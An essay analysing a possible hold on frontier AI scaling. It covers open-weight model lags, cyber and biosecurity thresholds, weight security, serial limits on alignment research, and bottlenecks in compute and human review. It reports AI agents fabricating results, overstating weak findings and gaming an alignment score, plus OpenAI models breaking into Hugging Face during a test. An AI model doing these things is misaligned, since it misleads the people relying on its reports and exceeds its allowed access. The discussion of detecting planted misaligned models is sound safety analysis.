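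The buffer for a capability usually ends when an open-weight model has it. Developers of these models publish the trained parameters, so anyone can download a copy, remove its safeguards and run it where nobody can monitor or withdraw it. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

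In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind closed models at hacking, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June, matched closed models from February on short tasks and from November 2025 on simulated attacks against whole networks. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, found that GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on hacking and about six months behind overall. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a lag at the upper end of AISI's range for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2.

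The lag can be longer for the hardest skills. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that in a joint British and American test in July, the open-weight model Kimi K3 did not run code of its choice on the target in any of 41 tasks. The best closed models succeeded in an average of 20. This advantage may be brief. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that a month later, GLM-5.3 trailed only two closed models in a comparison on the same benchmark. Its developer, Z.ai, delayed publishing the weights to strengthen its safeguards, which lengthened the buffer by two weeks.

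Toner suggests lengthening the buffer through limited delays like this one and through better forecasts, which let people start work before a capability exists. If forecasters give *F* months' warning, open-weight models lag by *L* months and a defence takes *D* months to put in place, the defence is ready in time if

*D* ≤ *F* + *L*.

With six months' warning and a five-month lag, a two-year programme finishes 13 months late. A delay that long is plausible. Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected defenders early access to Mythos Preview, and said at the time that defending the world's cyber infrastructure "might take years".

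A hold can give people the missing months to prepare for the next system while nobody is building it. It helps less with capabilities that closed models already have. If only the leading companies stop, open-weight developers could catch up within the 4 to 7 months that AISI measured. A hold that covers everyone prevents this, but existing capabilities may still spread as people find cheaper ways to run them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier within a year.

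### Software that can withstand attack

Critical software is the easiest candidate to measure, and recent tests show that it is far from ready. In December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. This shows how quickly a finding that a network is secure can go out of date. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and the network had no human defenders, so the result doesn't show that AI can defeat a good security team.

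Anthropic and about 50 partners used Mythos Preview to find more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software within weeks. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says that progress in defence now depends on how fast people can verify, disclose and patch flaws, rather than how fast they can find them. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* warns that faster discovery could create a systemic risk if repairs don't keep pace.

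A threshold should be based on the patches that users have installed, because attackers can use a published patch to find the flaw it fixes. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could work backwards from 18 Firefox patches to build eight working attacks. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox fixes into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, before users could receive the updates.

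Britain's National Cyber Security Centre tells organisations to deal with flaws within hours, take old systems offline if they cannot patch or monitor them, and keep tested backups, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. A regulator could turn this advice into a measurable threshold. For example, it might require 95% of a named list of power, water, hospital and payment operators to install critical fixes within 24 hours for six months running, and every operator on the list to restore its service from backups in an unannounced exercise.

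Sources disagree on whether operators could reach such a threshold. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* says that the team behind Firefox has "turned the corner" and that defenders can now win decisively. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a wave of critical flaws in October that strained emergency responders, and expects the rise in discoveries to take a long time to level off. Both could be right, since Firefox has a professional security team and automatic updates, which other operators may lack. A critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* points out that a hospital can't adapt as fast as a ransomware gang, which can change tactics in a week.

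### Pandemic defences and stolen models

Toner's list of biological defences includes screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, detecting outbreaks sooner and developing drugs that work against many pathogens. She offers it as a sketch because she is not a biosecurity expert. Regulators could measure the first three. They could have testers place disguised orders for dangerous DNA, and require suppliers to stop 99% of them. Governments could count their masks and time how quickly health agencies notice a simulated outbreak. A broad antiviral drug is a poor condition for ending the hold, because nobody knows when researchers will find one.

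The buffer for biological misuse may already be running out. In 2025 Toner thought this buffer had begun for models that could help novices make known pathogens. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the safeguards of the American comparison models did.

Theft of a frontier model's weights would end the buffer at once, since the thieves would have the model. One possible threshold is a limit on how fast data can leave the building, as in Plan A. A two-terabyte model would take more than six years to leave through a connection capped at 10 kilobytes per second. Insiders could still carry out a storage device, so a second threshold might require that hired attackers try for three months to steal a dummy file of the same size and fail. After Zero Energy, those attackers should have the best available models. Unlike the other conditions, this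 one is largely under the developer's control.

### Power, income and oversight

Safeguards against a seizure of power are much harder to measure. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo observes that a president can't use nuclear weapons to become a dictator at home, whereas superintelligence would be extremely effective in domestic politics. He wants companies to publish how they train their systems and exactly what values they put into them. A threshold could require this disclosure, along with proof that auditors can find secret loyalties planted in test models. It could also require that no single executive or minister be able to redirect large numbers of AI systems without others knowing and agreeing.

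A long hold could make this danger worse. Carlsmith's most salient concern about capability restraint is that it may concentrate power, especially if enforcing it pushes countries towards a single AI project. Withholding a model from the public can have a similar effect on a smaller scale. Fortune (2026) noted that when Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, it was effectively choosing who could use one of the most advanced hacking tools ever developed.

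Income support is easier to specify. In the Plan A scenario, only 8% of Americans still have paid work by 2036–37, and a citizens' dividend, funded by trading permits under a cap on compute, supports the rest. A practical threshold would be a law that starts payments automatically when employment falls by a set amount, and a trial showing that the money arrives within a month. The case for delaying scaling until income support is ready is weaker, because a government can compensate people late for lost wages but can't recover stolen weights. A dividend alone wouldn't prevent disempowerment, since its recipients would depend on whoever paid it.

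The last candidate is a regulator that can assess the next system. AISI, among the best-equipped public bodies in this field, spent five months building a cybersecurity test called Zero Energy. The Jakarta Post reports in *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) that a model solved it the first time AISI used it, and that AISI regards the results as a minimum for what the models can do. A test that has already been solved can't show how much more dangerous the next model is. The condition could therefore require a regulator to have, for each dangerous capability, at least one test that no existing model can solve, and to catch most of the deliberately misaligned models that outsiders slip into its reviews. Even a skilled regulator needs the authority to review enough models, and The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary review apparently doesn't cover open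 ones.

### The case against a long list

The list of institutions that must be ready has no natural end. If hospitals must be secure before scaling resumes, a similar argument applies to banks, election offices and hospitals in poorer countries. Even if each requirement is sensible, a government may never be able to say that society is ready. Preparations also become outdated as AI improves, so a standard of safety against any future system would be impossible to meet.

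Some defences need more capable AI. If a hold had begun before Mythos Preview existed, defenders would have had to look for those ten thousand flaws with weaker tools. Attackers would have had weaker tools too, so it matters whether better AI helps defenders more than attackers. It probably does for a company that can repair its own code quickly, but probably not for a hospital running software its supplier has abandoned.

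Each extra condition also makes an indefinite freeze more likely. If each condition has an independent 80% chance of being met within five years, the chance of meeting the full list in time is 80% with one condition, 51% with three and 26% with six. Background risk continues while the hold lasts. The assumption of independence is too pessimistic, because a government competent enough to meet one condition will probably meet others. But a longer list also gives anyone who wants a permanent hold more conditions to obstruct.

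An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that more extraordinary government interventions should have stronger justifications. Its example is nuclear nonproliferation, which has required decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. A worldwide hold on AI would be at least as extraordinary, so its advocates should have to explain why society can't make a given preparation while scaling continues.

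### Which conditions should be binding?

A compromise is to make a few conditions binding and the rest advisory. A condition should be binding if failing to meet it could cause irreversible damage and if people could meet it with existing technology. A regulator could also apply some conditions only to wide release, letting a developer train a system in a secure data centre but forbidding wide release until certain defences are in place. Defenders could use the new system in the meantime, as in Project Glasswing. This partly answers the objection that better AI is needed to build the defences.

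The table applies this approach to the six candidates. The numbers are illustrative.

| Condition | Possible threshold | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Secured model weights | AI-assisted attackers fail to steal a dummy file in three months | Binding before training |
| Capable regulator | Holds tests that no existing model solves and catches most planted failures | Binding before training |
| Safeguards against seizure of power | Published training methods, outside audits and shared control of large-scale use | Binding before training, with wider political reform advisory |
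| Critical software | 95% of listed operators install critical fixes within 24 hours | Binding before wide release |
| Pandemic defences | Suppliers stop 99% of disguised DNA orders, and stockpiles are full | Binding before wide release, with new drugs advisory |
| Income support | A law that starts payments automatically | Advisory |

Only three conditions can then prolong the hold itself. But a system can do damage before its release, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face during a test. The developer's safety case would therefore have to show that containment protects the outside world while the software used there is still vulnerable to attack.

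Conditions on release also work only to the extent that they cover the developers who could match the withheld model. If hospitals need two years to secure their systems and an open-weight developer outside the agreement matches the model after seven months, the remaining 17 months of the hold protect very little. A government would have to bring open-weight developers into the agreement or choose defences that operators can install before an outside developer catches up.

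Advisory conditions are easy to ignore, as are the public goals that replaced Anthropic's promise to pause. Income support is harder to ignore if the legislature passes it into law early, because payments then start without a new decision. A government could at least be required to publish its reasons for going ahead if the other conditions are unmet.

The power condition remains the weakest of the binding conditions. A government that meant to seize power could publish every training method and still appoint auditors who ignored violations. Foreign inspectors would be a better check, but they would need access to the secrets that rival states are least willing to share.

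## Which parts of alignment research cannot be hurried?

Developers who want a hold to end soon plan to put large numbers of AI researchers to work on alignment. Extra researchers help only with work that people or machines can do in parallel. Other work takes serial time, meaning calendar time that more researchers cannot shorten because each step has to finish before the next can start.

In 2022 Nate Soares gave a made-up example of how some research can't be sped up by adding people. Suppose that aligning a very capable AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 come in five-year pieces that separate people can work on at once, so 180 people would finish them in five years. The other 100 form four pieces that each take 25 years, no matter how many people work on them. The project therefore takes at least 25 years. If dangerous AI is 26 years away, anything that brings it two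 years closer is fatal, even if it also gets all 900 person-years of the divisible work done.

Soares thinks many people can study the behavior of existing models in parallel, but he expects theory to be mostly serial. General relativity, one of his examples, needed somebody to spend years rebuilding the basic concepts. He also thinks fields often form around slightly wrong ideas, which only a new generation can replace. If alignment needs three such replacements, five years will not be enough, no matter how many talented people join the field.

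Critics point out that his examples come from mathematics and theoretical physics, where work is unusually serial, whereas engineering can speed up greatly when a country mobilises for war. His defenders answer that alignment isn't yet an engineering problem, because nobody has specified what to build. Both sides could be right about different parts of the work.

### Amdahl's law

A formula from computer science, Amdahl's law, shows how much the serial part matters:

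speed-up = 1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*s*)

Here *f* is the share of the original time that nobody can shorten, and *s* is how many times faster the rest becomes. Suppose a project takes 100 months, 5 of which are spent waiting for experiments. If AI systems did the other 95 months' work instantly, the project would still take 5 months. With *f* at 5%, the speed-up can never exceed 20 times, however many AI researchers work on the project.

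| Share that cannot be shortened | Rest 10 times faster | Rest 100 times faster | Rest 1,000 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

Once the rest of the work is fast, reducing *f*, the share that cannot be sped up, helps more than speeding up the researchers again. With *f* at 5% and everything else 100 times faster, another tenfold gain in speed raises the overall speedup from 16.8 times to 19.6 times. Halving *f* instead raises it to 28.8 times.

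*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* applies this reasoning to forecasts that AI will soon automate AI research. But as *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) notes, Amdahl's formula assumes a fixed division between serial and parallel work, while researchers can redesign a project so that less of it is serial. The formula also treats the project as a single line of steps. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) points out that elapsed time in real projects depends on the critical path, the longest chain of steps that must follow one another. Speeding up a step outside that chain doesn't shorten the project. For example, if a report is already ready a week before the reviewers meet, finishing it another week earlier doesn't get it reviewed any sooner.

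Extra researchers can still be valuable when they don't bring the end date closer, because a safety case needs tests for many different failures. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) cites Gustafson's law, a counterpoint to Amdahl's law, in which additional capacity is used to take on more problems in the same time. A thousand AI researchers could run two-month tests for a thousand different failures at once, even though they couldn't finish any of those tests in a day.

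### Training runs

The longest single experiments in AI are training runs. Epoch AI lists training times of 95 days for GPT-4, 100 for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 89 for Llama 3.1-405B and 90 for Grok 3, all released between 2023 and 2025. Faster AI thinking can't shorten a run that is under way, because each update to the model starts from the result of the previous one.

More chips can shorten a training run, up to a point. Grok 3 used about 17 times as much compute as GPT-4 in slightly less time. At Grok 3's average rate, GPT-4's run would have taken between five and six days. The real saving would be smaller, because a developer can't spread a small run efficiently over a huge number of chips. During a hold, developers would repeat runs of roughly the same size on improving hardware, so those runs should get shorter if enough chips are available for safety work.

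Most alignment experiments don't require a full training run. The agents that Chen and colleagues studied trained small models in half an hour. In the 60-hour trial on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, an agent tested more than 50 sets of training data because it was changing only a late stage of the model's training. But researchers can't learn from small models or short stages which habits a large model picks up over months of reinforcement learning. Finding that out requires the long run, though researchers can reduce the wait by training several variants at once and stopping hopeless ones early.

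A hold also changes when long runs should begin. Epoch AI estimates that a run of more than about nine months is normally a mistake, because a developer who started later would have better algorithms and hardware. In a simple version of this argument, the best length is 1/*g* years, where *g* is the continuous yearly growth rate in what a day of training achieves. Epoch AI's estimates are that algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold. These give

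*g* = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.40,

or a best length of 8.6 months. If a hold froze algorithms and hardware kept improving, *g* would fall to 0.30 and the best length would rise to 40 months. Researchers would then gain little by putting off a long safety experiment until they had better methods, so they might as well start it on the first day.

### Failures that take time to appear

Some misbehaviour may emerge only after a system has been working for days or longer. Chen and colleagues expect research on such failures to require many long runs, and worry that alignment will then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. If each test takes two weeks and builds on the last, a line of research can produce at most 26 results a year.

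Running more copies of a model helps researchers find rare failures, but not failures that appear only after long use. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of misbehaving on any given day. A thousand copies running for one day have a 63% chance of revealing the problem. But if the misbehaviour depends on what the model has stored in its memory over a month, a million copies running for a day will not reveal it. A misaligned system that behaves well until people depend on it is an extreme case.

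*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) gives a more general reason why extra copies cannot replace a long test. It counts sequential decision-making among inherently serial problems, which computers cannot solve by doing all the steps in parallel. For example, an AI agent's tenth day of work depends on what happened during the first nine.

Faster AI can shorten a test of a month's independent work if everything around the model can speed up too. An agent serving simulated customers might get through the month in hours. However, a simulation gives the model more chances to recognise that it is being tested, and real customers and laboratory equipment don't speed up with the model. Testing smaller models instead helps little because many can't work independently for a month.

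Better planning can save some of this time. Chen and colleagues suggest looking for cheap, short measurements that predict the results of expensive, long experiments, and training a model to forecast which methods are worth testing. Such a measurement could replace a three-month test with a three-day one. But researchers would first have to complete some of the three-month tests to find out whether its predictions are reliable, and check again whenever the models changed substantially.

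### Experiments that wait for earlier results

Even short experiments add up when each depends on the last. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, had three AI agents write 117 computer science papers from start to finish. The agents averaged 4 to 13 hours per paper, and experiments took 67 to 83% of that time. If the other stages had taken no time, the agents would have finished only 1.2 to 1.5 times as fast. The true limit on the speedup is higher, because the experimental stage included writing and repairing code, which a faster AI could also speed up.

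Kimi Code, the fastest of the three agents, sometimes saved time by inventing results instead of running the experiments. In 77% of its papers, the reported results didn't match its own records, compared with 5% for Codex. Judging alignment research by speed risks rewarding the same shortcut.

The study by Chen and colleagues allows a similar estimate for alignment work. Five agents worked for up to 48 hours on about 150 methods, so each method took at most about 1.6 agent-hours on average, including half an hour of training. If thinking and scoring had been instant, the cycle would have been at most about 3.2 times as fast, and these experiments were exceptionally short.

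Researchers can sometimes avoid waiting for a result by running every possible follow-up experiment in advance. Suppose a project needs ten two-week experiments, and each has two possible results that determine the next experiment. Run one after another, they take 20 weeks. If the team runs each odd-numbered experiment together with both possible follow-ups, it finishes in 10 weeks but has to run 15 experiments. Running every experiment it might need at once would take two weeks but require 1,023 experiments. This approach depends on having plenty of compute and knowing the possible results in advance. After a surprising result, which is often the most informative kind, the team still has to plan the next experiment.

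Choosing experiments well is a better way to save time. A researcher who reaches the same conclusion in five rounds of experiments instead of ten halves the wait without making any experiment faster. AI systems with very good research judgement could therefore reduce *f*, the share of the work that cannot be sped up, which the simple version of Amdahl's law treats as fixed.

### New concepts

Before running an experiment, researchers have to turn a vague worry into a question that an experiment can answer. In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, Africa (2026) considers this and deciding which research directions matter to be the main bottleneck. He thinks AI can help brainstorm precise versions of a question but can't yet judge whether any of them captures the original concern. In March 2026, he thought that was unlikely to change within 18 months.

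Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes an experiment that shows how fast alignment research can go once someone has settled on a measure. The task was to train a strong model using a weaker model as its teacher, and the score was the share of the strong model's full ability that the training recovered. Two people reached 23% in seven days. Nine Claude agents then reached 97% after five more days and a combined 800 hours of research. Anthropic concluded that the main bottleneck was moving from proposing and carrying out ideas to designing evaluations. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the improvement then vanished in production. The agents had raised the score quickly, but the score was a poor guide to what would work in a real product.

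*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts, with low confidence, that most areas of capability research will become ten times faster before safety research does. Its main reasons are that capability research has clearer feedback and relies more on engineering than on new insights.

Adding researchers helps with new concepts if they think differently, because a larger number of independent approaches makes it more likely that one is right. Each approach still needs time to develop. Copies of a single AI model are not very independent. In the study by Chen and colleagues, 98% of the methods that agents proposed for reducing sycophancy used the same basic approach. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, remarks that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics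 than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects that developers will eventually make teams of AIs more varied than human teams.

Researchers can use small models to rule out some bad concepts quickly. If a definition of deception fails on a model they have deliberately made deceptive, they can discard the definition the same day. Success on small models is much weaker evidence that the definition will work for systems that reason in unfamiliar ways. Researchers also can't schedule insights, but funders can support several different approaches from the start instead of waiting for the favourite to fail.

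### Can faster thinking replace calendar time?

Soares's 25 years are years of human thought. An AI that thinks 100 times as fast as a person could work through the same chain of reasoning in three months. The work also wouldn't have to wait for a new generation of researchers to grow up, since a developer could train a new model on different material. If this is right, much of the apparent serial time is due to how slowly humans think.

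The argument depends on how fast each AI thinks rather than how many there are. A million copies working at human speed would still need 25 years to finish a chain of steps that must be done one after another. Trammell makes the same distinction for experiments, where more compute allows more of them to run at once but only technical advances, such as faster chips, shorten each one. A hold might restrict some of these advances, since a system that thinks ten times faster is arguably more capable.

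The reply is most convincing for theory. A mathematician's work is almost entirely thinking, and software can check a formal proof without waiting for a training run. Geoffrey Irving's proposed research on debate could therefore go much faster, as he expects. But a proof can still rest on the wrong definition, and people would need time to understand it before relying on it. It is also unclear whether present systems can produce the necessary ideas at any speed. None of the 117 papers that Zhang and colleagues collected was good enough for a leading conference, although newer models have since replaced the ones they used.

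When research depends on experiments that take a fixed time to run, faster thinking soon stops helping much. A ten-year research programme might consist of eight years of thinking and two years of waiting for results. Thinking 100 times faster would shorten it to about 25 months, and thinking 1,000 times faster would shorten it to just over 24.

Some critics of the Amdahl argument reply that AI might be exceptionally good at the step that slows people down. Suppose a project consists of 200 tasks that can all be done at once, of which 199 would each take people a year and one would take them 100 years. An AI that is half as fast as people at the short tasks but 100 times as fast at the long one would finish the project in two years. Such a speedup could matter if the long task is a difficult piece of reasoning, but it doesn't help if the task is watching what a deployed system does.

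AI researchers could also build tools that reduce the waiting. Trammell gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do that in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them over several rounds. With an accurate simulator of the production line, they could test many changes at once. Alignment researchers don't yet have a simulator of how a model will behave over months of real use.

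Institutional limits can delay alignment research, as can the time needed for thinking and experiments. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* argues that automated alignment research depends mainly on building institutional capacity. It criticises forecasts that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months. These forecasts assume that research productivity will rise along with AI capability. If the paper is right, organisations should build that capacity before a hold begins, because they can't rely on faster models to provide it.

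If theorists finish in three months but a study of long-term behaviour takes a year, the evidence isn't complete until the study ends. Researchers can start the study on existing systems before a hold begins, but they can't observe a successor until somebody has trained it, so part of the wait starts again with each new system.

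## Are compute and human review tighter limits than time?

Alignment researchers need chips to run experiments, people to judge the results, and time for each step to finish. A hold can ease the shortage of chips, because developers can move them from capability research to alignment research. It does much less to ease the shortage of human review, because AI systems can write papers far faster than experts can read them. Review is therefore probably the tightest limit on any research that people have to judge. Compute matters most for experiments on models nearly as large as the biggest ones.

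### Can more researchers make up for a shortage of chips?

Suppose AI systems give a laboratory ten times as many researchers but no extra chips. The added labour substitutes for compute if the researchers can choose better experiments or learn as much from smaller ones. But if every idea needs its own large experiment, most of the new researchers will have to wait for chips.

Economists describe the difference with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which here is the percentage by which companies raise their compute per researcher when researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute. If σ is above 1, compute and researchers are substitutes, and a company can largely make up for a shortage of one with more of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer one limits how much research the company can do.

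In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ from the wages, staff numbers and computing costs of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When they counted raw compute, they got 2.58, which makes researchers and compute strong substitutes. When they instead counted the experiments each company could run at the scale of its largest models, they got −0.10. σ can't be negative in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers can't replace such experiments at all.

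The estimates differ because raw compute became much cheaper relative to wages, while full-scale experiments became more expensive as the largest models grew. Companies shifted their spending towards compute, which suggests that they were substituting it for labor if compute was getting cheaper, but that they depended on it if the experiments they needed were getting more expensive.

The choice matters a great deal for automated research. In Whitfill and Wu's formula, research effort is

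*F* = (½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ,

where *K* is compute (or the number of full-scale experiments), *L* is labour, and the equal weights are an assumption made here for simplicity. The table shows how much research effort grows if *L* increases and *K* stays fixed.

| Elasticity σ | Effort with 10 times the researchers | Effort with 1,000 times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | 330 times |
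| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times |
| 0 | No change | No change |

Neither estimate is reliable enough to plan a hold around. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They also assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption is harmless if the true ratio was constant, but could badly distort the second estimate if the ratio changed.

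Later work hasn't settled the matter. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), including Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 findings inconclusive in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) does not model limits on experimental compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. A much cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Developers could ask their alignment teams the same questions, since the existing estimates cover AI research as a whole.

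### Compute for alignment during a hold

Much alignment research needs little compute. For example, the training runs in the study by Chen and colleagues took half an hour each. Carlsmith gives an important exception in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* If ordinary pretraining produced models that scheme against their developers, researchers would have to try different kinds of pretraining, and the compute they need would rise quickly.

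The amount of compute needed also depends on how far researchers can trust small experiments. If a run at a thousandth of full size is a reliable guide, a laboratory can do a thousand of them with the compute for one full-size run. Capability researchers can often extrapolate from small runs, but alignment researchers can't when the failure they are studying appears only in large models.

A hold eases the shortage of compute because the largest models stop growing. Under Whitfill and Wu's pessimistic estimate, compute stays scarce partly because each generation of models needs bigger experiments. If the size is fixed, new chips let a laboratory run more full-scale experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If that continued during a hold and alignment research kept the same share of the chips, alignment researchers could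 run about 11 times as many experiments of the same size after two years.

Developers can also reassign the chips they already have, but cancelling the next big training run would free relatively few of them. According to another estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs and the other 90% to experiments. Moving that 10% to experiments would increase their compute by only 11%, so most of the extra compute for alignment has to come from stopping capability experiments. If alignment had, say, 5% of the total before the hold and received half of the rest, its share would rise to 52.5%, more than ten times as much.

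Carlsmith expects a company that drops out of the race to be able to spend more of its resources on safety, but the company might instead use the spare chips to serve paying customers. It might also have less money. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI laboratories depend largely on outside investment, and investors who are paying for future capability may leave when it stops improving. Both risks strengthen Carlsmith's case for reserving compute for alignment in any hold.

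AI systems that do research need chips for their own reasoning as well as for their experiments. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much compute companies use for this reasoning. If it takes more compute than the experiments do, a laboratory with plenty of chips for experiments could still have too few to run enough AI researchers.

### Which results need human judgement?

Carlsmith sorts research by how people check it. In the kind that is easiest to check, researchers try to improve a number, such as how often a model deceives users in a fixed test. Ordinary empirical science is harder to check, because somebody has to decide whether an experiment was well designed and what its result means. But a wrong interpretation usually leads to predictions that later experiments can refute. He thinks much alignment research is ordinary empirical science, and he is fairly optimistic about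 automating it.

Conceptual research can't be tested this way before people have to rely on it. This research includes working out how an AI system might become dangerous, criticising a plan for aligning systems that nobody has built, and combining many findings into a safety case. People can judge such work only by thinking about the arguments and debating them. Carlsmith thinks humans have a weak record in such subjects, because philosophers and political thinkers disagree for generations in a way that physicists mostly don't. A reader commenting on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* adds that companies can ultimately judge capability research by the revenue it brings in, while alignment depends on human judgement that may be faulty.

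Carlsmith hopes that developers can build trustworthy automated researchers without major conceptual advances, then use them to improve the methods for checking conceptual work. Even under this plan, someone has to decide whether the empirical evidence, taken together, justifies trusting the systems.

Present AI systems are much better at carrying out research than at judging it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, one on the personas that language models adopt and the other on detecting when a model's input data has changed. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use for each paper and chips for experiments. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

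The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and started from hypotheses similar to the authors' own. But they abandoned the most ambitious hypotheses after testing them on small or artificial datasets, then presented the weak negative results as substantial findings. The authors gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Each agent spent less than half of its budget for model use, so a shortage of compute doesn't explain the failure.

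Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures, but they had not yet tested newer models such as Claude Opus 5. They could study only two papers because careful review of each one required days of work and an expert on its exact question.

### When output grows and the number of reviewers doesn't

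Suppose an alignment team's reviewers can check 20 results a week, and its researchers produce 16. AI then raises output tenfold to 160 a week, while the number of reviewers stays the same. The backlog grows by 140 results a week and reaches 7,280 after a year. Clearing it would take another seven years even if the team produced no new results. Doubling the number of reviewers would still leave the backlog growing by 120 a week.

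The AI systems can move on to the next experiment while people review earlier results. But the systems may then build dozens of studies on a flawed result before anyone reads it. If the reviewers try to read everything, they have an eighth of the usual time for each result.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes something similar at a software company, using data on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the chief technology officer set a goal of doubling output per engineer with AI. By April 2026 the number of pull requests had risen to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold.

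| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| Reviewed by AI | About 19% | About 84% |

If these shares apply to the same period as the growth in output, the number of pull requests with a written human comment rose by about two thirds, slightly more than the number of reviewers did. Each reviewer therefore did roughly as much careful reviewing as before, and approved much of the extra work without comment. The number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

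The company saw no sudden drop in quality. Developers reversed about the same share of changes as before, and AI-written changes were no more likely to need a quick repair. He and colleagues caution that these measures miss many defects, and they studied only one company. A similar decline in human review would be more dangerous for an alignment team. Programmers can test their code and fix it when customers complain, but an alignment team that wrongly concludes a model is safe may find out only after the model has caused harm.

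### AI reviewers, samples and proofs

AI reviewers could filter the results before people see them. Suppose 32 of the 160 results a week are sound and 128 are not. A strict AI reviewer that passes half of the sound results and 1% of the unsound ones would leave about 17 for people to check, which they can manage. The filter discards half of the sound results, but that is acceptable because AI produces so many. People would still receive 16 sound results a week, compared with about three at the same success rate before output grew.

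This works much less well if the AI reviewer shares the author's faults. Suppose two of the 128 unsound results contain an error that every copy of the model overlooks, so both pass the filter. They made up about 1% of the original output but are now about 10% of what people see. Their errors may also be the hardest for people to notice.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons to expect such errors even from AI systems that aren't trying to sabotage the research. Training on human feedback rewards work that looks correct to people, so the mistakes that survive tend to be those people miss. AI systems also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might store a test for scheming in a file whose name reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. And because copies of a model share their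 weights and training data, their errors are more correlated than those of separate human researchers.

A laboratory could avoid shared weights by using another company's model as the reviewer, but the two models would still have learned from much of the same data and from people with similar biases. Human reviewers also share faults and make inconsistent decisions. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in which two committees judged the same papers and disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. An AI reviewer could therefore be useful even if it is far from perfect, as long as someone has measured what it misses.

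The evidence on AI reviewers is mixed so far. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, an AI reviewer found many of the same faults as the human experts, but it listed the most serious ones alongside trivial complaints. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their papers. An outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts. Because both papers were bad, the team couldn't tell whether the stricter AI reviewer could recognise a good paper or would have rejected anything. Researchers could test this by giving it excellent human papers and papers with planted errors, including subtle reasoning mistakes.

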